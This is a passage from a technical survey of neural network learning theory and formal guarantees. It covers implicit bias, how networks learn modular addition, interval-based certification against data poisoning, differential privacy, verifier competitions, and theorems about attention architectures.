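| 1 | 0.379 | 0.811 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.996 |

Every row fits the example perfectly. With a large α, training is lazy and finds the solution closest to zero, as the plain linear model would when started from zero weights. With a small α, it finds a solution that gives x₁ almost no weight. On the input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.007.

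A preference like this, which nobody wrote into the loss, is an implicit bias of gradient descent. In this model we can derive it completely. Many people believe that training deep networks favors simple functions, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theorists have made this precise only in special settings. They also list as an open problem whether deep networks minimize any exact measure of complexity.

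Kunin and colleagues offer a general recipe for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. They split the neurons into dormant ones, which are still close to zero, and active ones. Their procedure, alternating gradient flows (AGF), repeats two phases:

- Each dormant neuron turns toward the direction in which its output correlates best with the current error. The strength of this correlation is its utility. The neuron whose utility has accumulated fastest becomes active.
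- The active neurons together minimize the loss, which changes the error that the dormant neurons respond to.

In the example, each product uᵢvᵢ counts as a neuron. At the start, the maximum utility is 1 for w₁ and 2 for w₂, so w₂ becomes active first. Minimizing the loss over w₂ alone gives w₂ = 1. The error is then zero, so w₁ never becomes active, as in the last row of the table. Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches gradient flow as α tends to zero for models of this product form. For other two-layer networks, they find numerical agreement but have no general proof.

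### How a network adds modulo 23

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock with p hours, so 15 + 12 is 4 modulo 23. Researchers now often use it to test theories of training, because people can work out from a small network's weights how it learned to do the addition.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers modulo p = 23. After training, each neuron's weights formed two waves of the same frequency k. Its weight from the input number j was proportional to cos(ωj + φ), and its weight to the score for answer j was proportional to cos(ωj + ψ), where ω = 2πk/p. The two phases satisfied ψ = 2φ.

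To see why this works, suppose the activation is squaring instead of ReLU. For inputs x and y, the neuron computes (cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))², which contains a term in cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). Multiplying this term by the output weight cos(ωj + 2φ) produces a term in cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is greatest when j is the right answer. The product also contains unwanted terms that depend on φ, but these cancel when summed over the neurons of each frequency, because their phases are spread around the whole circle.

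He et al. prove that if the neurons cover all frequencies equally and the cancellation is exact, the score of j is proportional to the sum of −1, p/2 if j = x + y, p/4 if j = 2x, and p/4 if j = 2y, where the equalities are modulo p. For 5 + 9 with p = 23, the correct answer 14 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 10 and 18 score 4.75, and everything else scores −1. The two spurious peaks are a flaw in the method, but they are always lower than the true one. As the weights grow, the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer.

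An experiment on the trained ReLU network supports this explanation. The useful term comes from the even part of the activation, the part that treats x and −x alike. Replacing ReLU with |x| or x² after training left accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with x or x³, which have no even part, reduced accuracy to about 4%, the level of guessing.

### Why training produces waves

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about such a network. The reverse question is which circuit the network implements, which a researcher can answer by studying the finished weights. The forward question is why training on these data had to produce that circuit, which is harder to answer because other functions fit the training pairs equally well.

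Training sometimes does produce one of the others. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, with random labels on a tenth of them. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, determined the outcome:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits every training pair, random labels included, and gets the test pairs wrong |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly every training pair and gets nearly all the test pairs right |
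| 0.0005 | Learns addition and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Training fails |

He and colleagues answer part of the forward question with equations for the early stage of training. While the weights are tiny, the network gives every answer almost the same probability, so the neurons don't influence one another. Nor do the frequencies within a neuron. For each frequency, let A and B be the sizes of its input and output waves, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment of their phases. Then, approximately,

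dA/dt = 2pAB cos D

dB/dt = pA² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4B − A²/B) sin D.

Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger waves align faster. Suppose all the waves start at the same size κ. In these equations, a perfectly aligned wave reaches infinite size at time 0.62/(pκ). A wave that starts 60 degrees out of alignment takes about 0.68/(pκ), but it has grown only about tenfold when the first becomes infinite. He et al. prove that, with high probability, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate its neuron. They compare this to a lottery in which the tickets are assigned at initialization.

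The proof simplifies training by assuming gradient flow, the squaring activation and a special tiny initialization, and it covers only the period before the network's outputs move away from uniform. He and colleagues note that squaring often trains badly in practice because a few neurons outgrow the rest. For ReLU, they prove that a gradient step also pushes a neuron toward multiples of its main frequency, but the push toward the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about r².

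The training set is also a problem because it contains every pair. If the loss tends to zero on every pair, the network gives the right answer everywhere, and we don't need a theory of its features to know this. Such a theory would be useful when some pairs are missing. Experiments by He and colleagues studied that case by training on 75% of the pairs. The network first reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and about 70% on the test pairs, because it could answer y + x if it had seen x + y. It failed on the pairs it had seen in neither order. Test accuracy climbed to 100% only later, as weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. Their explanation of this delayed improvement, known as grokking, rests on measurements rather than on a theorem.

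Kunin and colleagues predict the order in which a whole network learns its frequencies. They represent each number by a cyclic shift of one template vector, whose frequencies can have different strengths. They prove that a dormant neuron's utility is greatest when its weights are waves of the template's strongest frequency. Once a group of at least six neurons has fitted that frequency, the utility has the same form with that frequency removed, so the network learns the next strongest one. Their lower bound on the waiting time grows eightfold when a frequency's strength halves.

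They tested this with p = 20, 18 neurons and a template with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss stays at about 6.56, then drops to 1.56, 0.31 and 0. Gradient descent learned the frequencies in the predicted order and stayed close to a simulation of AGF. But the analysis assumes that the neurons in each group become active at the same moment, and nobody has proved that AGF approximates gradient flow for this network.

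In the usual encoding, which gives each number its own coordinate, all frequencies have the same strength. They therefore tie in the predicted order, and the initial phases have to break the tie, as in the lottery.

Wang and colleagues object that He and colleagues assume what they should explain by writing the weights as waves from the outset. They derive the waves from the data instead. If we fix the first number x, the right answer is the second number shifted by x. While the weights are small, the main terms of the gradient depend on the data only through these shifts. The equations separate into independent parts if we write the weights in terms of patterns F that every shift only multiplies by a constant. For a shift by one, this means F(y + 1) = ωF(y), so F(y) is proportional to ω^y. F must return to its starting value after p steps, so ω^p = 1. The only such patterns are the waves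 of the p-hour clock.

The same method works for other operations. For XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, the predicted patterns are Hadamard vectors, whose entries all have the same size but differ in sign. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, and the neurons that grew developed these patterns. A prediction made from the data alone comes much closer to answering the forward question than a description of the finished circuit does.

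They also checked the approximation neuron by neuron, but only for p = 7 and 50 neurons. They ran both real training and the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. Guessing among the three frequencies would be right for a third. They don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

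The simplified equations also depend on the second derivative of the activation at zero. For tanh this derivative is zero, and in their experiments tanh networks did very poorly on the test pairs. Yet Zhu's proof that the training error vanishes is for tanh.

### From averages to a single function

Outside small examples, learning mechanics consists mostly of coarse laws. The best known are scaling laws, in which the test loss within a family of architectures falls as a power of network size, amount of data and amount of computation. People have measured these laws, but no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Many theorists also believe that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet stated it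 precisely or proved it.

If someone proved a coarse law, what it averages over would determine whether it is a formal statement about one learned function.

Some laws describe an average over training runs. The earlier two-weight model, trained on (1, 1) from standard normal weights, predicts 1 on (1, 0) on average, but a single run typically differs from that by about 0.7. To apply such a law to a single trained network, we also need a bound on how much the runs vary. Zhu's proof uses the matrix Bernstein inequality for this, showing that one random network's kernel is probably close to the average.

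Other laws average over inputs. A theorem that predicted a particular network's test loss would be a formal statement about its learned function, but a weak one, because an average doesn't identify which inputs the network gets wrong. If a classifier's error rate is one in 10,000, it is wrong on 100 inputs out of a million, and those could be any 100.

A few conservation laws hold for every training run, not just on average. In the example above, uᵢ² − vᵢ² stayed constant because doubling uᵢ and halving vᵢ leaves the function unchanged. ReLU networks and attention layers have similar symmetries, each of which gives a quantity that gradient flow conserves exactly and small-batch training changes slightly. These laws describe relations between the weights, and two networks that satisfy the same relations can compute different functions.

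For some image generators, theorists have come closer to calculating the learned function itself. Simon and colleagues cite work that assumes a generator builds each part of an image from nearby parts and adapts to the shapes in it. Theorists use such assumptions to make accurate quantitative predictions of how trained generators behave. But the theorists assume a bias that training is supposed to have produced, and deriving that bias from gradient descent is a separate task.

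## Bounding every model that training could produce

Even if nobody can derive the function that training produces, it may be possible to compute a region of weights that is certain to contain the trained weights. If every network in the region has some property, the trained network has it too. This is useful when someone may have mislabeled training examples, tampered with them or asked for their deletion, because nobody can retrain on every dataset that could result.

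The standard tool is abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. It replaces each operation g with a set version G such that g(u) is in G(U) whenever u is in U. Chaining these set versions through the forward pass, the gradient and the update gives a final set that contains the whole reachable set, though it may also contain weights that training could never reach. The method is sound, meaning it never proves anything false, though it may fail to prove something true.

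The best argument for this approach is that it follows the training loop people run. It doesn't need a convex loss, an extremely wide network or infinitely small steps, and its conclusions cover datasets nobody has tried.

### One weight and an uncertain label

The simplest sets are intervals. For example, suppose the earlier one-weight model w·x trains on the input 1 with step size ½, and its weight starts at 0, but the label y can be anywhere in [1.9, 2.1] instead of exactly 2. The gradient is w − y, so each step is w ← w − ½(w − y). The rule for subtracting intervals is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

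In the first step the gradient lies in [−2.1, −1.9], so the new weight lies in [0.95, 1.05], which is exactly right. In the second step, the rule puts the gradient in [0.95, 1.05] − [1.9, 2.1] = [−1.15, −0.85] and the weight in [1.375, 1.625]. But the weight after two steps is ¾y, so its true range is [1.425, 1.575]. The gap then widens:

| Step | True range | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.95, 1.05] | [0.95, 1.05] |
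| 2 | [1.425, 1.575] | [1.375, 1.625] |
| 3 | [1.66, 1.84] | [1.51, 1.99] |
| 4 | [1.78, 1.97] | [1.47, 2.28] |
| 10 | [1.90, 2.10] | [−3.67, 7.66] |

After t steps the true width is 0.2(1 − 0.5ᵗ), which stays below 0.2, while the interval's width is 0.2(1.5ᵗ − 1), which grows without limit. By step 10 the interval is too wide to establish that the weight is positive.

The lower end at step 2 comes from an impossible combination of values. A gradient of −0.85 requires a weight of 1.05 and a label of 1.9, but the weight is 1.05 only if the label is 2.1. The update then subtracts half of this gradient from a weight of 0.95, so it uses two different values for the same weight. This happens because intervals keep the range of each quantity but not the correlations between quantities.

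Rewriting the update as ½w + ½y fixes the problem here, because the weight then appears only once and intervals give the true range at every step. A network has no such easy fix, since each gradient depends on many weights through several layers.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, show that this growth is general. Each update adds η times the width of the gradient's interval to the width of the weight's interval, so the weight's interval can never shrink, even when a step brings all the true runs closer together. For convex losses, they also show that training on intervals can begin to diverge once the weight's interval overlaps the optimum. In the example, the two overlap at step 3, and the lower end of the weight's interval moves backwards at step 4.

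### Bounding an update when the data may change

Lorenz and colleagues let every feature of every training example vary slightly. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT), Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) allow three kinds of change to at most n examples: small changes to features and labels, removal, and replacement with anything. They fix the initial weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate, so each guarantee holds for one seed.

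AGT keeps an interval for every weight. At each step it computes an interval for each example's gradient, combines these into an interval for the average gradient, and updates the weights. How it combines them depends on the kind of change. Suppose that for one weight, a batch of four examples has gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3, and that n = 1:

| Allowed change | Calculation | Range of the average |
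|---|---|---|
| Remove one example | Leave out the largest or the smallest gradient | 2 to 3.67 |
| Replace one example with anything | Leave out the largest gradient and add −6, or leave out the smallest and add 6 | 0 to 4.25 |
| Change one example so that its gradient moves by at most 0.4 | Add or subtract 0.4 from the total | 2.9 to 3.1 |

When training examples can be replaced, the training program must clip each gradient to a fixed range, here −6 to 6. Otherwise a single extreme example could move a weight any distance.

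These calculations are fast, and AGT usually less than doubles training time. But they loosen the bounds further. AGT picks the worst example separately for each weight, although a real change would affect the same example for every weight. It also allows n new changes in every batch.

For any measure of damage, the worst case over all allowed datasets is no worse than the worst case over all weights in the final region. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) used this inequality in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. To certify one prediction, we run the input through the network with an interval for each weight. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change to the data could have altered the prediction.

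### Keeping track of correlations

Another way to bound the final weights is to treat the whole training run as one optimization problem. The data, the weights at every step and the gradients become variables, and the training equations become constraints. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible values of each final weight. In the one-weight example, the same variable y appears in every step and all the constraints are linear, so the solver finds the true range.

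Networks need more complicated constraints. Each ReLU needs a yes-or-no variable for every example at every step, and multiplying weights by activations makes some constraints quadratic. The resulting mixed-integer program can describe training exactly but is hard to solve. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need 100 million yes-or-no variables for its ReLUs alone. Letting these variables take any value from 0 to 1 and replacing each product with linear inequalities that enclose it gives a linear program, which is easier to solve but has looser bounds.

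Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues compared these methods on a model with 10 parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points in the shape of two half-moons. One label could be wrong. The total width is the sum of the widths of the 10 parameter ranges:

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear program, whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
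| Mixed-integer program, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

They also retrained the model with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn, and found that one of these retrained models attained each bound from the last method. The method in the third row also uses the exact constraints, but it keeps only a separate interval for each parameter between steps, and its total width is 13 times larger. So most of the looseness in this experiment comes from losing correlations between steps.

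Even exact intervals for the final weights can allow predictions that no trained model would make. In the two-weight model with the same uncertain label, both weights end at half the label, so the prediction on (1, −1) is always 0. If we know only that each weight lies in [0.95, 1.05], the prediction could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by putting the test predictions into the same optimization problem. The solver then returns the most damaging change to the data and a proof that nothing worse is possible. If it runs out of time, its best bound so far is still valid. Their experiments use a single linear layer. With 100 half-moon points and a one-hour limit, the solver found the exact worst case only for attacks that flipped fewer than six labels. On all their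 small datasets, the earlier methods certified 0% of the test predictions.

### Certified results

On larger problems, researchers use intervals and limit how much training they have to cover. In this table, certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model provably gets right whatever the allowed changes:

| Task | What was trained | What may vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons (Lorenz and colleagues) | Three-layer network, up to 100 passes through 1,000 points | Every feature, by 0.001 | 75% certified accuracy |
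| Handwritten 1s and 7s (Lorenz and colleagues) | Three-layer network, up to 100 passes through 9,831 images | Every pixel, by 0.0001 | 60% certified accuracy |
| Household electricity use (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues) | One hidden layer of 50 neurons, about 200 steps | Up to all 10,000 examples in a batch, within limits | A useful bound on the mean squared error |
| Retinal scans (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues) | Last layers of a small image network, two passes | Labels in batches of 6,000 | With fewer than about 600 wrong labels per batch, certified accuracy stays above the accuracy before fine-tuning |

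In the first two rows, the certificates also cover equally small changes to the test inputs. Guessing would be right about half the time on both tasks, so 60% is a modest result, especially for such tiny changes.

Starting close to the final weights helps. Lorenz and colleagues found that pretraining on 100 trusted examples raised certified accuracy, and that more pretraining raised it further. Their formula for interval growth implies that shorter runs give tighter bounds. They also argue for small steps, but in their experiments learning rates from 0.01 to 10 gave similar results, and the best was 1. In the one-weight example, a step size of 1 takes the weight to the label in one step and leaves an interval exactly 0.2 wide, which suggests why larger steps can help. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues found that large batches help because n changed examples are then a smaller share of each batch.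 They also found that guarantees are weaker for wider or deeper networks.

Certifying a group of models instead of one ordinary network can give stronger guarantees. Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier method, divides the training data among thousands of separate models and combines their predictions by vote, so a wrong label can affect only one model and one vote. On handwritten digits, this always gave better guarantees against wrong labels than AGT did, but it took 3,000 models and about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for AGT.

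The same intervals can certify that a prediction wouldn't change if people withdrew their data. If a prediction is stable under the removal of any 10 examples, retraining without those examples, with the same seed and data order, would give the same answer. A company could keep using its model for that query until deletion requests covered more than 10 examples. The stored weights would still depend on the deleted data, though, so the certificate doesn't replace deletion.

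*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses AGT to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The paper first bounds how much replacing one training example can change the loss. The average of this change over all datasets bounds the expected gap, but AGT starts from only one dataset. The paper therefore computes bounds for datasets that differ from that one in k examples, multiplies each by e^(−βk), and takes the largest value. With n training examples, β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the expected gap is at most about 3.9 times this largest value.

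They applied this to hateful-tweet classifiers that take their inputs from language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. Training changed only the small classifier, so the bound doesn't cover the training of the language model. They acknowledge that deeper networks or longer training can make the bound vacuous.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the distribution of training outcomes. A randomized training program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of outcomes,

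P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

S can be any set of learned functions, such as all those that predict more than 1.25 on some input. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and training on one dataset produces a function in S with probability 1/8, then training on any neighboring dataset does so with probability between about 0.113 and 0.138.

The usual method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit. Changing one record can then shift the update only slightly, and the noise hides the shift. The proof uses the clipping limit, the amount of noise and the number of steps, but not the network's architecture, so it applies to networks far too large for interval methods. However, the noise often makes the trained networks less accurate.

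Another option is to train normally and add noise to each prediction. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard method for a model that answers 0 or 1. The method adds noise z with density proportional to e^(−ε|z|) to the answer and releases 1 if the total is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Replacing one training record can change the model's answer by at most 1, so it changes the density of the total at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. With ε = 1, however, the noise flips about 30% of the answers.

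AGT can reduce this noise. If a prediction is stable under any n replacements, the noise can come from a Cauchy distribution with scale (6/ε)·e^(−εn/6). At ε = 1, this noise flips fewer than 0.1% of answers when n = 50. For a prediction near the decision boundary with n = 1, it flips about 47%, which is worse than the standard method. Even very stable predictions need some noise, because the size of the noise depends on the data and could itself reveal something about a record.

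In one experiment, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 100 neurons on 40,000 film reviews. The language model GPT-2 had first turned each review into 768 numbers. On this and two other tasks, their method kept nearly the full accuracy with ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. Training took only three or four passes through the data, with very large batches.

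*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) combines the two approaches by using interval bounds to decide how much noise to add during training. For small ε, the method was more accurate than DP-SGD with the same training settings on handwritten digits and film reviews. Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that it works for fewer models than other private training methods.

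The privacy guarantee also weakens quickly as more records change. With δ = 0, changing k records multiplies ε by k, so for ε = 1 and ten records, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of about 22,000. Even a perfect guarantee for one record doesn't determine what the network learned, because a program that ignores its data and returns random weights satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

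## Guarantees that do not depend on the training run

Interval methods have to follow every step of training, which limits them to short runs and fairly small models. Proofs about the finished weights, or proofs that hold for every possible setting of the weights, avoid this problem.

People who deploy a network have good reason to want a proof about its final weights, because those are the weights they run. The proof holds whether the weights came from clean data, poisoned data, an unlucky seed or a bug in the optimizer. If the check fails, they can train again and check the new weights.

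### Bounding a two-neuron network

A verifier takes a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it fails. For example, take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose we want to prove that f(x) is below 2.1 for every x from −2 to 2.

Interval bounds are the quickest method. The first neuron receives x + 1, which lies in [−1, 3], so its output lies in [0, 3]. The second receives x − 1, which lies in [−3, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives the range [−1, 3] for f, which is too wide because intervals again lose the correlation between the two neurons.

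CROWN avoids some of this looseness by using straight lines in x as bounds. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a between 0 and 1. So the first neuron's output is at most 0.75x + 1.5, and the second's is at least a(x − 1). With a = 0.75, the terms in x cancel:

f(x) ≤ 0.75x + 1.5 − 0.75(x − 1) = 2.25.

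The slope matters because a = 0 gives the same bound of 3 as intervals. A version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

A bound of 2.25 still doesn't prove the property. Constraint solvers turn the problem around and ask whether any x gives f(x) ≥ 2.1. George and colleagues name Reluplex and Marabou as examples for networks built from linear pieces. Such a solver treats each ReLU as either on (passing its input through) or off (returning 0). Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide whether a solution exists. Here there are four cases:

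| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to −1 | 0 |
| On | Off | −1 to 1 | x + 1, which is at most 2 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Off | On | None | – |

No case reaches 2.1, so the property holds. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and verification is NP-hard in general, so solvers try to split as few neurons as possible.

Branch and bound combines the two methods by splitting a neuron only when the linear bounds are too loose. In the example, splitting the first neuron is enough. If it is off, f(x) is at most 0. If it is on, we can use slope 1 for the second neuron, so f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2.

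A skeptic can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but needs a certificate to confirm that no counterexample exists. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a certificate as a tree that records each split and, for each final case, a combination of the linear constraints that leads to a contradiction. In the example, the tree has one split and two final cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proof tree can be exponential in the number of neurons.

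### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. These are some of its results:

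| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stability of the controlled system | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | Ten safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
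| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes can't alter the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | As above | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | As above | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table was not the hardest to verify. Some VGGNet-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528. The transformers have only two or three layers, but the team that proposed them removed the easy images, those where a simple method already gave a proof or a counterexample was easy to find.

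Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose unsound verifiers, because few of its problems are likely to have counterexamples. ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results on other sets.

Verification can be slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten categories) correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the answer is right and stays right if every pixel changes by up to 2/255. It reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A wider version of the network classified 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and the share of timeouts rose to 14.3%.

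The refutations are useful too. In a secondary track, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in all 50 problems about whether collision-avoidance networks were monotonic. For the sentence filter, a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence.

Verifiers are programs and may themselves have bugs. On a problem set with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT received eight. Vibecheck, which came second overall, received no penalties on any problem set, although its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like the competition to require proofs that a separate program can check.

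Some researchers have started to apply these methods to pretrained language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes a set of possible vectors for each token and passes these sets through the layers of models such as BERT-tiny. The aim is to show that a finding about an attention head, such as which token it attends to most, also holds for similar inputs. When the sets covered every change within a distance of 0.002, the bounds were too loose to tell two heads apart, but sets based on paraphrases of a sentence did distinguish them.

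### BlockCert's certificates for TinyLlama

Another way to handle a large model is to certify one block at a time and combine the results. Andric (2025) tries this in *BlockCert* with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters in 22 blocks. Andric copies each block into a simpler format, keeping the same weights, and runs the copy and the original on the same inputs. The certificate records how far their outputs differ and includes fingerprints of the files.

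A theorem, which Andric proved in Lean, combines the blocks. A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. Suppose that block i and its copy differ by at most εᵢ on every input, and that both are Lᵢ-Lipschitz. The later blocks can then magnify an error from block i by at most the product of their constants. For two blocks, the total error is at most ε₀L₁ + ε₁. For n blocks it is at most

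Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ ⋯ Lₙ₋₁.

Lean has checked this implication, but nobody has proved its hypotheses for TinyLlama. The values of εᵢ are the largest differences on ten prompts with a total of 251 tokens, so they are only lower bounds on the largest differences over all inputs, and the theorem requires upper bounds.

The Lipschitz constants are also a problem. Andric's estimates for five of the blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000, and they depend partly on bounds that hold only within a small region. If all the later blocks had the smallest of these constants, the first block's error of 0.002 could contribute more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the final error, but the largest difference Andric observed in the assembled model was 2.13. In another experiment, Andric scaled down part of block 15, which changed the block's output by up to 4.26, and the change grew only about tenfold by the end of the network.

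So the certificates are reproducible measurements, and Andric describes them as evidence only for the tested prompts. For those prompts, we could find the total error more easily by running both complete models and comparing them. We don't know whether the theorem's hypotheses hold for other prompts.

Even a proven bound would show only that the copy behaves like the original, not that either model behaves well. The copy is also no easier to understand, since it has the same weights.

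### Theorems that hold for all weights

Theorems about an architecture avoid the cost of checking millions of particular weights. Sadek and Yilmaz (2026) prove one in *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation*. In digital pathology, a program may cut an image of a tissue slide into thousands of tiles and turn each tile into a vector xᵢ. A network gives each tile a score sᵢ, and attention pooling combines the tiles into a weighted average:

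pooled vector = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ).

Slides have different numbers of tiles, so software pads the shorter lists with dummy rows. A common mistake is to set the dummy vectors to zero but leave their weights in the denominator, which makes the result depend on the amount of padding. For example, two tiles with equal scores and values of 2 and 6 should average to 4, but adding two dummy rows with the same score reduces the result to 8/4 = 2.

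In the correct version, wᵢ is zero for every dummy row, and the output is zero if there are no real tiles. Sadek and Yilmaz prove in Lean that the output of this version doesn't depend on the padding or the order of the rows. The proof is short. Dummy rows add zero to both sums, and reordering the terms of a finite sum doesn't change its value.

The theorem holds for any scorer that computes each tile's score from that tile alone, and for any finite number of tiles and any vector size. Each additional ReLU makes a network harder for a verifier to check, but the proof doesn't depend on the scorer's size. Sadek and Yilmaz also link the theorem to real code for lists of three and five rows, assuming exact arithmetic. The theorem doesn't cover networks that mix information between tiles before pooling.

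Sadek and Yilmaz acknowledge that their result does not establish accuracy. The guarantee that padding does not affect the output holds equally for a network that labels every slide healthy and for one that detects tumors.

### How many attention heads a function needs

Other theorems that hold for all weights show what an architecture can't compute. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) study a single attention layer that takes n bits as input and outputs yes or no. There are no other hidden layers, but the vectors can be any size. The layer is made up of attention heads, which each compute their own weighted average, and the paper examines how many heads are needed to compute a given function.

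A head's attention weight for bit xᵢ has the form ρᵢ·α^(xᵢ). Since xᵢ is 0 or 1, this equals ρᵢ(1 + (α − 1)xᵢ), which is linear in xᵢ. The weighted sum N(x) and the total weight D(x) are therefore linear in the bits (up to a constant), and each head contributes N(x)/D(x), with D(x) > 0. The layer outputs yes when a constant c plus the sum of these fractions is positive.

With one head, c + N/D is positive exactly when cD + N is positive, and cD + N is linear. No linear function can separate the inputs 01 and 10 from 00 and 11, so one head can't compute whether two bits differ. With H heads, multiplying the output by all the denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same sign as the output.

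For functions that depend only on how many bits are 1, this leads to an exact answer. List the function's values for zero ones, one one, and so on up to n, and count how often the value changes. The polynomial must cross zero at each change, so it needs at least that many heads. Viswanathan and colleagues also construct weights that achieve this number. For four bits:

| Function | Values for 0 to 4 ones | Heads needed |
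|---|---|---|
| At least two ones | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Exactly two ones | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| An odd number of ones (parity) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 |

Parity of n bits therefore needs exactly n heads. An AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours, and they have since passed Lean's checks. Other researchers independently found the same count for a similar model without positional embeddings.

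This theorem implies that training cannot produce a three-head layer of this kind that computes the parity of four bits correctly on every input, whatever the dataset, optimizer or seed. But it only rules functions out, so although suitable weights exist with four heads, it doesn't establish that gradient descent finds them. It also covers only a single layer, and the networks people use have many.

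### Properties that a designer can build in

Architectures can also guarantee useful behavior. If the last step of a controller computes 5·tanh(z), its output stays between −5 and 5 whatever the earlier layers do.

A designer can limit the Lipschitz constant in a similar way. Dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector makes every linear layer 1-Lipschitz. ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network is too. If such a classifier's top score is 3 and the next highest is 1.6, the gap is 1.4. A change to the input can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2 times the length of the change, so the answer is guaranteed, without any search, to be robust to any change shorter than 1.4/√2, or about 0.99.

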